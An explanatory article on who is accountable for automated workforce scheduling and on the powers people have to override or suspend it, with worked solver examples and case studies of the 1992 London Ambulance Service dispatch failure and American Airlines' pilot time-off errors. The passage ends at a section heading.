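# Who is accountable for automated workforce scheduling, and who can override or suspend it

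## How automated scheduling works and where people can intervene

Automated workforce scheduling is the use of software to decide who works, when, where and on what. Hospitals, shops, warehouses, airlines and delivery companies rely on it. A scheduling system assigns people to shifts, trips or tasks, or changes those assignments, with or without a person approving each one. Its operators are the people who run it day to day, such as crew schedulers, dispatchers and shop managers.

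*An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (Li, Zhang and Mak-Hau, 2025) traces mathematical research on shift scheduling back to 1954. The difficulty of working out who is responsible for a particular shift is newer. When a supervisor wrote the week's shifts on paper, a worker with a bad shift knew whom to ask. With software, the same shift may follow from a forecast, a pay table, a rest rule and a default setting chosen by four different people, none of whom picked that worker for that shift.

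### How common such systems are

The main evidence from employers comes from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about "algorithmic management", meaning software that wholly or partly automates tasks that human managers traditionally did. According to the OECD's summary, 90% of American managers reported that their firm had at least one such tool, compared with 81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan.

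Those figures count firms that use software for any of fifteen purposes, only one of which is allocating work schedules. A firm that only logs working hours therefore counts as an adopter. The survey also groups together tools that instruct workers, which cover schedules, activities, clients and task instructions. Adoption of these tools averaged 69% in the four European countries and 25% in Japan, so the share of firms that schedule by software cannot be higher than that. In the United States, the upper limit remains about 90%.

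*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 70,316 people across the European Union in late 2024 and early 2025. The interviewers asked whether a digital device allocated people's rosters or shift hours automatically, with little or no human input. About 24% of workers answered yes, from 10% in Greece and Bulgaria to 32% in Spain. Workers can misjudge this, since someone who receives shifts on a phone may not know whether software chose them or only delivered them. Still, this figure is a better guide to how widely automated scheduling is used than the employer survey's figure of 79% of European firms.

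### From forecast to the day itself

A large employer's system usually works through six steps, and a person can step in at each.

Automated scheduling starts with a demand forecast. A supermarket chain predicts customers per half hour from past sales, the season and planned promotions, while a hospital predicts occupied beds. Because the forecast is based on past data, a manager may have relevant information that it lacks, such as that the road outside will close on Thursday.

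The system then uses a ratio, such as cashiers per hundred customers or nurses per ward, to turn forecast demand into a staffing requirement. Somebody in the company has to choose that ratio, which determines how hard people will work and how long customers will wait. Some employers skip the forecast and set the requirement directly. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes a system that the water utility of Suita, a Japanese city, has used for 14 staff since May 2026. It requires at least six people on ordinary weekdays and exactly six on weekends and holidays, with two of them at a branch office every day.

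The next step is shift creation, in which the system divides the requirement into shifts that a person can work, each with a start time, length and breaks. Researchers distinguish this from "days-off scheduling", which sets the days each person works, and call the two together "tour scheduling".

Names first appear at the fourth step, assignment, when the system matches people to shifts using their contracts, skills, pay and approved leave. Not everything workers submit affects the result. The Suita system schedules around leave that staff have registered, but although it also reads a file of requested days off, the current version doesn't use that file in its rules or scoring. Workers there who need a requested day off have to rely on the people who prepare and review the draft schedule.

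Workers plan their lives around a schedule once it is published. In Suita, staff see the draft before publication, and review, revision and final checking take about an hour a month. *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2021) describes a German retirement community where more people took part in scheduling before it tried new software. Team leaders collected requests for days off in a paper notebook and drafted the month's schedule. A central planner, who did no care work himself, then checked the draft for legality and cost, changed it where he saw fit and sent it back.

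The last stage is making changes on the day, such as when someone calls in sick, a delivery arrives late or a flight diverts. A late change is one the employer makes shortly before the work begins (airlines call it "close-in"). Uhde and colleagues used interviews at the retirement community to write a short, deliberately idealised story in which a leader fills such a gap by contacting one of two colleagues he knows would agree to stand in. Software can search a far longer list in a second, but it can take those two colleagues' willingness into account only if somebody has recorded it.

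People can take weeks to decide how to correct the staffing ratio, and the correction affects every schedule that follows. On the morning of a shift, a dispatcher may have only minutes to make a correction, which affects that shift alone. Most of the controls that companies advertise to operators apply at this late stage.

### The assignment problem

The part of the system that does the matching is the solver: it searches for the assignment with the best score under the rules it has been given. Let $x_{ws}$ equal 1 if worker $w$ takes shift $s$, and 0 otherwise. Let $c_{ws}$ be the cost of that pairing, $d_s$ the number of people that shift $s$ needs, $u_s$ the number of places left empty, and $p_s$ the penalty for each empty place. The solver then has to

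$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_{w}\sum_{s} c_{ws}\,x_{ws} \;+\; \sum_{s} p_s\,u_s$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{w} x_{ws} + u_s \ge d_s \ \text{ and }\ u_s \ge 0 \ \text{ for every shift } s,$$

together with all the other hard constraints. A hard constraint is a rule the solver may never break, such as a limit on shifts per week. A soft constraint is a preference it may break at a stated cost in its score.

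Making shift coverage a soft requirement, as this version does, is a design choice. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) sets out the stricter form, which minimises labour cost and requires every shift to have its minimum staff. An employer that is short of people may get no schedule under the strict form, whereas the penalty allows a schedule with understaffed shifts, and the size of $p_s$ determines which shifts those are.

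### A closing shift and an opening shift

For example, a shop might need to fill a closing shift on Monday from 15:00 to 23:00 and an opening shift on Tuesday from 06:00 to 14:00. Ana costs €120 a shift, and Ben, who has worked there longer, costs €124. The solver adds a €200 penalty for each empty shift, so it will fill both if it can.

| Closing shift | Opening shift | Total cost | Rest between the two shifts |
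|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | €240 | 7 hours |
| Ana | Ben | €244 | No one works both |
| Ben | Ana | €244 | No one works both |
| Ben | Ben | €248 | 7 hours |

The solver picks the first row because it saves the shop €4. Ana therefore locks up at 23:00 and unlocks at 06:00, which leaves her seven hours to get home, sleep and come back.

Now the company adds a rule that everyone must have at least 11 hours between shifts. For this pair of shifts, the rule is $x_{w,\text{close}} + x_{w,\text{open}} \le 1$ for each worker $w$, so nobody may take both. This rules out the schedules in the first and last rows, and the cheapest remaining schedule costs €244. The search method has not changed. Both times the solver returned the cheapest schedule the rules allowed, so a complaint about Ana's Tuesday should go to whoever set the rules.

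Suppose the company had made rest a soft constraint instead. With a penalty of €3, giving Ana both shifts costs €243, and the solver still does it. With a penalty of €5, it costs €245 and the solver chooses another schedule, so the rule seems to work in an ordinary week. But when Ben falls ill, the only alternative is to leave one of the shifts empty, which costs €320, so the solver gives Ana both. A soft rest rule that worked for months fails on the first day the shop is short of staff, which is when tired people are most likely to be asked to work more.

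The wording of a hard rule also affects which shifts it prevents. The rostering model in *Enhancing Genetic Algorithms with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) has three eight-hour shifts a day and a hard constraint against a morning shift straight after a night shift. If the shifts run back to back, that constraint alone would still let someone finish an afternoon shift and start again eight hours later. A rule stated in hours covers pairs that nobody thought to list, but only within the period being scheduled. If a shop plans each week separately, the 11-hour rule misses a short gap between Sunday's closing shift and Monday's opening shift unless someone feeds the end of one week into the next. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this kind of problem for weekly days off. When they scheduled each month without data from the month before, they found 16 cases in which a staff member received too many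 days off in a week that straddled two months.

### Who sets the rules

The dispute in the shop was about one missing rule, but real systems contain many rules and weights, and much of the policy is in the weights. *A study on constraint extraction and exception exclusion in care worker scheduling* (2025) takes the simplest approach, which is to count every broken preference equally and minimise the total. The Suita developers had no agreed monetary value for a fair spread of weekends, so they tried different sets of weights, consulted the staff member who prepares the roster, and kept the set whose rosters operational staff found acceptable.

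The weights set a clear ranking. Having a second manager on duty when only one is required has a weight of 1, while an excessive gap between colleagues in monthly holidays off has a weight of 400,000 per unit. Over the 245 days in the published test, the second-manager preference could add at most 245 points to the score, so it could never outweigh a single unit of holiday unfairness. That may well be the right order for a water utility, but staff would have no way to see it from the finished roster.

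Designers face a harder choice when a roster cannot meet every rule, because they must decide which rule to relax. The developers of the Suita system decided in advance to relax days off before headcount. If the system finds no roster that meets every hard constraint, it tries again, keeping the headcount, the management cover and the branch-office duty but allowing shortages in weekly days off at a very high penalty. The developers tested this by moving the monthly staff meeting from the third Thursday to the third Monday. No roster then met the normal rules, and the second attempt gave five people one day off instead of two in a week of September 2026. The system marks these shortages on a checking sheet, and the developers treat the output as a reference for revising the inputs, which is much better than leaving the shortages unmarked in a finished roster.

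The second attempt also starts when the solver reaches its 600-second limit without having shown that the normal rules are incompatible. A reviewer who takes every roster from a second attempt as proof that no roster can meet the normal rules may accept lost days off that a longer run would have avoided.

Some rules are also left out because they seem too obvious to write down. *OptiTree* (2025), a paper on using language models to write optimisation problems, lists forgetting to enforce minimum rest among the typical errors in staff rostering. In experiments by Li and colleagues, language models that turned a plain description of a scheduling problem into mathematics in one step got no more than 55% of cases right in any trial, compared with a consistent 90% when expert-written templates supplied the formulas. Newer models probably do better than those of 2025, but the problem lies partly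 in the description, because a shop manager who asks for "both shifts covered as cheaply as possible" will not mention that staff need time to sleep between shifts.

### Who answers for them

A forecaster, a payroll department, a software supplier and a shop manager all contribute to Ana's Tuesday shift, but each can truthfully deny having chosen it. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers whose firms use algorithmic management had observed unclear accountability when a decision turned out wrong. This was narrowly the most common complaint, as 27% cited logic they could not follow and 27% cited poor protection of workers' health. Nearly 90% of managers also reported that their firm had at least one of the safeguards covered by the survey: risk assessments, audits, guidelines, ethics officers or boards, complaint channels and consultation with workers. A firm can have all of these without giving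 anyone the authority to add the rest rule on Monday afternoon.

An accountable owner fills that gap. This is the named person who answers for what the system does and has the power and budget to change or stop it. The owner needs a budget because rules cost money. The rest rule costs the shop €4 each time it applies, and an owner who cannot approve that cost across a thousand shops does not control the rule.

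The owner sets the system's authority limit, which states what the system may decide without a person's approval. For example, the limit might let it fill vacant shifts up to two days ahead but require a manager's approval for later shifts. A person overrides the system by changing or reversing one or more of its decisions while it keeps running. Suspending the system, or one of its functions, stops it from making further decisions. The fallback is the method prepared for assigning work while the system is suspended or has failed.

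### Four powers that people confuse

Companies often promise "human override" without specifying what the human can do. The term can refer to at least four different powers, and a person may hold one without the others.

The most familiar intervention is changing one assignment. The shop manager takes Ana off the opening shift and puts Ben on. The manager needs to be able to lock this change, because Ana is still €4 cheaper and the next scheduling run will otherwise put her back. The manager also needs to see what else the change affects. Before the Suita utility had its software, staff there found that moving one person could break another requirement, so each correction led to more checking.

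Reversing a batch deals with a fault that has spread. If someone loads the wrong pay table on Sunday night, every shop in the chain may have bad assignments by morning, too many to correct one by one. Someone has to withdraw the whole run and restore the earlier schedule, which requires a saved copy and a record of which decisions came from the faulty run. Reversal becomes less useful with time, because once workers have seen their shifts, swapped some and booked childcare around the rest, it causes many late changes of its own, as American Airlines discovered when its system approved time off that it should have refused.

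People can change the system's authority limit by narrowing what it may decide. The software still calculates schedules, but with new restrictions. For example, a manager may have to approve every late change, or the system may be limited to certain shops or barred from scheduling an opening shift right after a closing shift. Someone who can only edit individual assignments will have to correct a recurring mistake every week. Different people often hold these two powers. In Suita, staff can adjust the draft roster, but they cannot turn a preference into a firm requirement through the interface, because that requires modifying the underlying model. A manager in such a workplace needs a way to contact the developer, and the owner must be able to give the developer instructions.

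Suspension means stopping the whole system or just one function, such as automatic late changes, while monthly planning continues. Suspending a function goes further than narrowing it, which still lets the system propose assignments for someone to approve. During a suspension, people make the assignments themselves.

Human review, in which a person re-examines an automated decision at the affected worker's request, is different from all of these. Ana may ask for a review and get her Tuesday back, but if the reviewer has no way to get the missing rule added, Ben or someone else will have the same seven hours next week.

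### What stopping costs

When an organization suspends an automated scheduling system, people have to assign shifts themselves, and they may have less time and information than the software had. The shop still opens at 06:00 and the ward still needs nurses, so, unlike switching off many machines, suspending the system does not lead to a safe state.

The last published schedule stays usable for a while without updates, but it becomes less accurate as people fall ill, swap shifts and go on leave. How long it lasts depends on the work. A small office might manage for a fortnight with a printed roster and a telephone. An airline in a storm can run out of usable crew assignments within hours. When Southwest Airlines' crew scheduling broke down in December 2022, the airline had far more assignments to repair than its staff could handle.

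In the Suita case, the staff member in charge of the roster estimated that a month's schedule for a small office used to take 12 to 18 hours of work over two or three days, and takes two to three hours with the system. These are one person's estimates from experience, not timed measurements, so they should not be scaled up directly to a hospital of 5,000. Still, scheduling by hand clearly takes longer, and an employer that cuts its planning staff to match the shorter time no longer has the staff hours to return to manual scheduling if it has to.

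The utility in Suita may also lack the skill to make a roster by hand. The old method depended on an experienced person who knew the work rules well, and the utility already worried about what would happen when that person was away. After some years of automated drafts, fewer people will have practised making rosters manually. But if the program's second attempt also finds no roster, it ends without producing a new file, and the staff have to manage without one.

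Suspending the software can also remove protection, because the software that assigns shifts often also checks rest periods and consecutive working days. In Suita, staff had found consecutive working days particularly burdensome to check by hand. A manager filling gaps from a spreadsheet can easily recreate Ana's seven-hour night. A better design lets an operator stop the software from assigning shifts while it continues to check each manual assignment against the hard constraints.

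Leaving a faulty system running is also a decision, and it can do more harm than suspending the system. If the fault affects only late changes, suspending that function and keeping the monthly plan may cause little disruption. If the fault is in the data on who is qualified or available, every new assignment adds to the repair work, so stopping early saves effort even when the fallback is slow. To judge whether to suspend the system, the person on duty needs to know beforehand how many assignments the fallback can handle in an hour and how many the operation will need.

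## London Ambulance Service, 1992: automated dispatch without a working fallback

In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service had to pull back from a faulty dispatch system a day and a half after it began relying mainly on software to choose which ambulance to send to each emergency call. The service covered just over 600 square miles and took 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day. The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). Its three investigators were the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former industrial conciliator. They criticised both the ambulance service and the health authority, which oversaw the service and had commissioned the inquiry.

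### What the software decided

Under the old paper method, a control assistant wrote each call on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague picked out duplicates and passed the form to the allocator for the north-east, north-west or south of London. The allocator chose an ambulance using paper records of each vehicle and reports from radio operators. A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station or had a radio operator call the crew. National standards allowed three minutes for the whole process. The method was slow and relied on memory, and everyone who gave evidence wanted technology to improve it.

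The computer-aided dispatch system combined most of these jobs. A call taker typed in the details, and the software proposed the nearest available ambulance. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the incident, the call taker could accept the proposal and send it. Otherwise, a specialist allocator had to choose. The 11-minute rule limited the system's authority, but the software calculated the time from its own record of ambulance locations, so a proposal based on a wrong location could still satisfy the rule.

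To keep that record accurate, the system needed each vehicle's position from tracking equipment and each crew's status, which crews reported by pressing buttons in a set order on a terminal in the ambulance. Both were unreliable in trials. Radio black spots blocked messages, and the channels became overloaded when crews logged on at shift changes. Crews sometimes forgot to press a button during a difficult job or took a different vehicle from the one allocated. An error in a formula made the software miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet, and nobody corrected it until October 1992.

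Managers repeatedly accused crews of deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this and concluded from the circumstantial evidence that misuse was at most one cause among many.

### The deadline and the warnings

The chief executive, John Wilby, set the budget and a completion date of 8 January 1992 without discussing either with the service's board. Consultants from Arthur Andersen had advised him to allow 19 months and £1.5 million for a ready-made system, and significantly more time and money if none was suitable. The service chose a custom-built system and allowed about 15 months from the start of work on the specification.

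Most of the suppliers who met the project team questioned the deadline. The team told them it was not negotiable, and no bid that missed it reached the shortlist. The winning consortium bid £937,463, about £700,000 less than its nearest rival. Only £35,000 of the winning bid was for the dispatch software. The health authority's purchasing rules favoured the lowest bid and gave little guidance on judging quality. Systems Options, the small firm that was to write the software, had built administrative systems for emergency services but never a dispatch system. In a reference for the firm, a fire service that was one of its customers expressed concern about whether it could keep delivering on time. The reference arrived four days before the board approved the purchase, and board members told the inquiry that nobody had informed them of it.

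The service expected Systems Options to manage the project, but the contract did not say so. Instead, a contract analyst managed it with the service's director of support services, who also had his normal duties. When they missed the January date, the service began introducing the system in stages. At first, call takers used the computer and printed the call details for allocators. Later, allocators in some divisions also received vehicle positions and crew status on screen, but they still chose the ambulance.

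During those months the software kept changing, and nobody tested the complete system. Systems Options sometimes altered the software at a user's request outside the change procedure, so parts that had passed a test could develop new faults. In March 1992 the service's systems manager reported that the software linking the computers to the radio system was failing almost daily. He asked for a test of the whole communications network under load and a written implementation plan signed by all parties. His report never went to the board. The chief executive drew on it when he wrote to the regional health authority on 1 April, agreeing that communications needed testing but adding that there was no evidence the full software would be unreliable. The investigators replied that an emergency system needs positive evidence from tests that it will work.

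Warnings also came from outside. Nigel Spearing, a London member of parliament, told Parliament that he had met the board's chairman for over an hour on 14 September and warned him that activating the system together with new rosters in October would be gambling with Londoners' lives (Hansard, 1992). Two weeks later, a junior minister wrote to Spearing that the computer system was functioning correctly.

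By the day of the full launch, staff had logged 1,513 problems, and 81 were still open. Two of these were in a category that the ambulance service defined as preventing the system from operating until fixed. Another 44 were in the category for faults that would worsen the service to patients.

The inquiry attributed the decision to go live to management without naming the person who made it. It called relying on computer-generated allocations alone a high-risk move, and found the final decision difficult to understand given the known faults. An accountable owner should have made this decision, and could have asked to see the open faults and test results and postponed the launch. People who knew about the faults had little power to delay, and many staff believed they could lose their jobs for challenging a deadline. The board could have insisted on a delay, but it received too little information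 and did not ask for more.

### Removing the means of correction

Until the launch, operators could override the system. The allocator for each division worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher, and they had paper copies of the calls. If the computer showed the wrong status for a crew, they could correct it and send a different ambulance.

At 07:00 on Monday 26 October the service began dispatching across all of London at once, using only the system's proposals. It removed the paper records and rearranged the room, so staff sat in unfamiliar places, away from the colleagues they had solved problems with before. Allocators no longer sat with the radio operators, or with the staff who handled "exception messages", the alerts the software produced when a report was missing or did not fit. Managers also told staff to minimise voice contact with crews.

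The inquiry found that the computer system worked the same way on those two days as it had before. Staff had seen its errors already, but now found it extremely difficult to intervene. An allocator could still look for a better ambulance, but had to find out where it really was without the paper record or the radio operator at the next desk. Selecting a vehicle on the screen also blocked it from every other call while the allocator checked.

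### Two days of failure

Few calls came in at first, and staff coped with the errors. As the day got busier, the software had the wrong position or status for more and more vehicles. It sent several ambulances to one incident, or sent a distant one when a closer crew was free. With fewer ambulances shown as available, allocators took longer to find one and calls waited. The software also took longer to assess distant vehicles, so it slowed down as the shortage grew.

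Missing reports also created extra work. If a crew's status had not followed the expected sequence, the software returned the call to the waiting list even though an ambulance had dealt with it. It also issued an exception message, and unanswered messages generated more messages. The growing lists slowed the system further, and entries scrolled off the top of the screen, so staff could easily miss them. At one point someone cleared the exception queue to speed up the system, which probably left more calls without an ambulance.

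Patients who were still waiting rang again. There were too few call takers, and the average wait for an answer peaked at around ten minutes on 26 October. Late arrivals and angry members of the public frustrated crews, and the inquiry thought this may have led them to miss more button presses or swap more vehicles, which would have made the computer's records even less accurate. Limiting voice contact let more data messages through to crews, but without conversation nobody corrected the wrong and duplicate allocations.

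The health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament on 28 October that there had been exceptional circumstances, including a dramatic increase in calls. The investigators found that ambulances carried fewer patients than the October average on both days. Adjusted for repeat calls, the number of calls was only 6% above average. When the report came out, Bottomley told Parliament that her earlier explanation was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993). Managers who believe that demand is the problem may wait for a quieter hour instead of suspending the system, but here the system was producing much of its own load.

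### Going back to manual dispatch

On the afternoon of Tuesday 27 October, the control room went back to the semi-manual method it had used before the launch. The inquiry does not name the person who made this decision either. Wilby resigned the next day, and Bottomley announced that from 11 pm staff would support the computer with direct voice contact where necessary. The Independent reported that organisers of Nupe, the public employees' union, would have preferred to shut the system down.

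| | Semi-manual: before 26 October, and 27 October to 4 November | Full automation: 26 and 27 October | Manual: from 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the call | Computer, with a printed copy | Computer only | Paper |
| Choosing the ambulance | Staff, using paper records and contact with stations | Software proposals, with an allocator if no ambulance was within 11 minutes | Staff |
| Sending it | Mostly by computer, with radio to clear up misunderstandings | Computer, with as little voice contact as possible | Radio or telephone |
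| Automatic switch to a second server | Not set up | Specified, but no record of a test | Not applicable |

The semi-manual method worked reasonably well for a week, helped by extra call takers. Then, shortly after 2 am on 4 November, the computers slowed and locked up. Staff restarted their workstations, as Systems Options had taught them, but this didn't fix the problem. They listened to recordings of the calls to make sure they had missed none, took advice from senior managers and switched to paper and voice. Few calls were coming in at that hour, so the disruption was small.

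About three weeks earlier, a Systems Options programmer had left some code in the system by mistake. Each time staff sent a vehicle, the code took up a little of the central server's memory and never released it, and eventually the memory ran out. The inquiry blamed carelessness and poor checks on software changes, although it doubted that conventional testing would have found the fault.

A second server should have taken over. Systems Options had provided this backup only for the paperless version of the system, and the printers were a stopgap from January that was never part of the design. When the service returned to the method its staff trusted, it was therefore using a version that had no automatic backup and that nobody had tested for a server failure.

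Working fully on paper was also harder than before automation. *The Golden Circle*, McGrath's study based on interviews and observation at the service, found that the service had removed its conveyor belts when it installed the 1992 system. Staff briefly tried to keep the computerised call taking, but printing problems made it too risky, so they went back to handwriting every call. Without the belts, the service had to employ people to carry the forms across the room. The control room became crowded and noisy as the service hired more staff and calls increased.

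### Responsibility and the claims about deaths

The service's board had no statutory standing. The regional health authority kept legal responsibility for the service but tried not to interfere, and its general manager repeatedly raised concerns but accepted the chief executive's reassurances. Neither the board nor the authority commissioned a full independent review of the project. The inquiry concluded that lines of accountability "looked secure on paper" but had not worked in practice.

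The board's chairman, Jim Harris, resigned when the report came out. In a radio interview summarised in Learning on Screen's *Jim Harris on the London Ambulance computer crash*, he accepted responsibility for the board's failure but argued that it had acted properly in questioning managers, who had assured it that the system and staff were ready. The report supports his account of those assurances. But the board could have asked for the results of a full test, and would have learned that no full test had been run.

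Press reports attributed 10 to 20 deaths to the failure. The inquiry stated that only a coroner's court could determine whether a delay had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for a patient's death in any of them. That period began almost a year before the launch, and the report does not give the number of cases that concerned the two days in October. The findings therefore do not support the figure of 20 deaths, but they cannot rule out that delays harmed patients. The investigators recognised that delays caused distress.

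### The replacement of 1996

The inquiry recommended introducing the next system in stages over up to four years. Software would propose which ambulance to send only in the last stage, at first as a suggestion to allocators. Call takers could send ambulances based on its proposals only once staff had total confidence in them.

New managers moved more slowly, perhaps too slowly. In June 1994 an eleven-year-old girl, Nasima Begum, died of complications from a kidney condition after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. A second public inquiry found continuing weaknesses in management and almost no modern technology. In April 1995 the service began work on a system that only recorded calls and looked up addresses, while staff still chose the ambulances.

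McGrath describes how the service's IT director first rewired the control room and replaced the emergency telephone system. Control room staff, including some known sceptics, then tried two prototypes and helped develop one. Building three data-entry screens took nearly nine months, because the director went at a pace everyone could manage. The system was due in September 1995. When the launch slipped to December, staff objected to learning the system just before New Year's Eve, the busiest night of the year, and managers moved the launch to January 1996.

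Ambulances reached 74% of emergencies within 14 minutes on average in 1995, and 91% in the last quarter of 1996. The share reached within eight minutes rose from 16% to 36%. These gains cannot all be attributed to the software, because the recovery programme also included extra funding, a new control room and changes to rosters and to where crews waited for calls. But the new system avoided the main technical weakness of 1992, because it could record a call without data on where every ambulance was. It also did not need crews to cooperate by pressing the right buttons, which may explain why the director could leave them out of the project, although the 1993 report had recommended that they share ownership of any new system.

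The service's dispatch computers failed again on a Saturday night in March 2009. They were down for almost two hours, and staff took calls by hand, located crews on maps and spoke to them by radio, according to Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009). The service denied newspaper claims that as many as 25 patients had waited up to an hour for help.

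## American Airlines: the system that approved time off it should have refused

American Airlines' scheduling software approved pilots' requests for time off that it should have refused, in November 2017 and again in July 2022. The airline had to deal with thousands of wrong approvals at once, whereas staff in London had struggled to correct ambulance assignments one at a time. Each approval had also gone to a pilot who had asked for the time off and might want to keep it.

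### How a pilot gets a day off

American's pilots bid each month for the trips they want to fly, and the airline awards them by seniority. A trip, or "sequence", is a series of flights that starts and ends at the pilot's home base. Pilots also bid for vacation. The Allied Pilots Association's *2023 Tentative Agreement* (2023), a proposed contract between the airline and its pilots' union, defines a vacation day as a 24-hour period, awarded through the vacation bid, in which the pilot is free from all duty.

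After the monthly schedule award, pilots can still use the trading system to ask to add, drop or swap trips, an airline spokesman explained in WUSF's *A scheduling glitch temporarily canceled thousands of American Airlines flights*. A dropped trip goes into "open time", the pool of trips without a pilot, where a colleague can pick it up. If nobody does, the airline can use an on-call reserve pilot.

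Before approving a drop, the software therefore has to check whether enough pilots will be left. In *American Airlines Pilots ALL Get Christmas Off*, a 2017 thread on a pilots' forum, one pilot wrote that the software showed the result by coloring a trip green if the pilot could drop it into open time or take it as paid vacation, and red if the pilot had to keep it.

### November 2017: Christmas off

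On 24 November 2017 American discovered that too many December trips had turned green. The airline said the error had let too many pilots schedule vacation, while the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *American Airlines faces pilot shortage for holiday season* described pilots dropping flights that nobody else was available to fly. Both descriptions fit the forum pilot's account, in which a green trip allowed either. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *American Airlines and pilots association reach a deal* reported that the check on cover failed because the system showed enough crew for some flights that did not have enough.

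The same forum pilot claimed that the fault lasted a few hours and that someone switched the trading system off before pilots at Phoenix and the west coast bases could benefit. A company memo listed affected flights from Dallas-Fort Worth, Philadelphia, Boston, Miami, New York, Salt Lake City and Charlotte. It listed none from Phoenix or the west coast, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

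The union counted more than 15,000 flights between 17 and 31 December that lacked a captain, a first officer or both, about 15% of the airline's flights in that period. It also counted about 19,000 empty cockpit seats. If each flight needed two pilots, roughly 4,000 flights had no pilots and 11,000 had one, so headlines about 15,000 flights "without pilots" overstated the problem. The union based its figure on information from the airline, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Glitch leaves American short pilots for thousands of flights* (2017), but the airline declined to give a number.

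American let the time off stand and offered pilots 150% of normal pay, which it described as the most the contract allowed, to fly certain open trips. It planned to cover others with reserve pilots, of whom it has more in December. The union filed a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract. It objected that management had acted without consulting it and had wrongly restricted premium pay. It also warned pilots deciding whether to give up Christmas that nobody could guarantee they would receive the 150%.

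By 30 November the airline said "a few hundred" flights still lacked pilots. The union, which could see crew assignments in the system, replied the same day that thousands still did, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Airline, union disagree on flights still needing pilots* (2017). The next day they reached an agreement in principle and the union withdrew its grievance. Neither disclosed the terms, but both expected the airline to fly its full schedule. Ryanair had fared much worse that September, announcing more than 20,000 cancellations after it mishandled a move to a new holiday system.

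### July 2022: the trips that came back

The second error occurred overnight on 1–2 July 2022, at the start of the Independence Day weekend, in a system called Trip Trade with Open Time. The most specific explanation comes from a travel blog post, View from the Wing's *American Airlines May Have Further Sabotaged Their Operation With One Scheduling Mistake*. According to the post, the airline had few pilots to spare that month and meant to stop some of them from trading trips, but its update let them drop all their trips. American confirmed only that the system had allowed certain trades it should have blocked.

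American told its pilots that it had suspended this system and a second trading system while it looked for the fault. The suspension prevented further wrong approvals and left the rest of crew scheduling running, though pilots temporarily lost a tool they used to arrange their lives. By that afternoon the airline said it had restored the "vast majority" of the trips.

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
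| Union: flights short of at least one pilot | More than 15,000, from 17 to 31 December | More than 12,000 in July |
| Union: other measure | About 19,000 empty cockpit seats | More than 37,000 flying hours |
| Airline | "A few hundred" flights still open on 30 November | No count; "vast majority" of trips restored |
| Pay | 150% offered; final terms undisclosed | Triple pay for affected trips, by most accounts |

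Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *Programming Glitch Left American Airlines With 12,000 Flights in July Without Pilots* (2022) attributes the often-repeated figure of 2,000 dropped sequences to unnamed insiders quoted by a Twitter user. The figure of 37,000 hours came from the union's president, Ed Sicher, according to Bloomberg's *American Airlines Says Trips Restored After Technical Glitch* (2022). At about 80 flying hours a month, that is a month's work for more than 450 pilots.

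### Limits on volume and rate

If the check on each request is wrong, it can let every request through. An employer can guard against this by limiting the total volume of approvals the system can grant and how fast they can accumulate.

Some numerical limits cannot stop many people from dropping trips at once. APFA's *JCBA Section 10* (2019), a letter of agreement between American and its flight attendants' union, bars the attendants' trading system from awarding a trade that would take someone above 115 credited hours. That rule protects against one person taking on too much work, but it does not limit drops, because every drop reduces the hours of the person making it.

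Here is an example with invented numbers. An airline base has 50 reserve pilots for 24 December, and each can cover one dropped trip. The first limit is a floor of 30 reserves. If $R$ is the number of reserves and $D$ the number of drops already approved, the system may approve another only while

$$R - D > 30.$$

With 50 reserves, the system approves 20 drops and refuses the rest. The second limit stops all approvals once the system has approved 25 drops in one clock hour, and only a person can restart them.

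Now suppose 200 pilots ask to drop their trips. If they rush, 6 requests arrive between 01:00 and 02:00, 14 in the next hour, 60 in the third and 120 in the fourth. The hourly limit alone would allow 6, then 14, then 25 before halting, a total of 45. The table also covers requests arriving at a steady ten an hour, and a fault that makes the system count 500 reserves instead of 50.

| Requests | Reserve count | Stopped by floor alone | Stopped by hourly limit alone | Stopped by both together |
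|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | Correct | 180 | 155 | 180 |
| Rush | Wrong | 0 | 155 | 155 |
| Ten an hour | Correct | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Ten an hour | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is closest to what happened in 2017, when the system overstated the available crew. A floor on reserves doesn't help if the reserve count is wrong, but the hourly limit still works because it only counts approvals. The limit leaves the base with only five spare reserves, but every trip has a pilot. Without the limit, the base would have 200 dropped trips and 50 pilots to fly them.

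If the blog's explanation of 2022 is right, the fault lay in the trading permissions, and a software update that switches off one rule can switch off others stored with it. The hourly limit should therefore run separately from the trading system and keep its own count. If such a limit had halted approvals after 100 drops that night, about 1,900 of the reported 2,000 sequences would have stayed assigned. Whether 100 is a sensible limit depends on how many drops American approves on an ordinary night. If the limit keeps halting legitimate trades, pilots will be annoyed and staff will get used to restarting the system without checking why it stopped.

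Restarting it also takes judgement. In the example, the halt comes at about 03:25, and whoever is on duty has to compare the reserve count with another record before allowing more drops. The case in the last row of the table, where both limits fail, also needs a daily limit. At ten an hour, all 200 requests arrive within 20 hours. If those hours fell on one calendar day, a limit of 40 drops a day would stop 160 of them. Requests spread over several days could still get past it.

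### Why putting a trip back is hard

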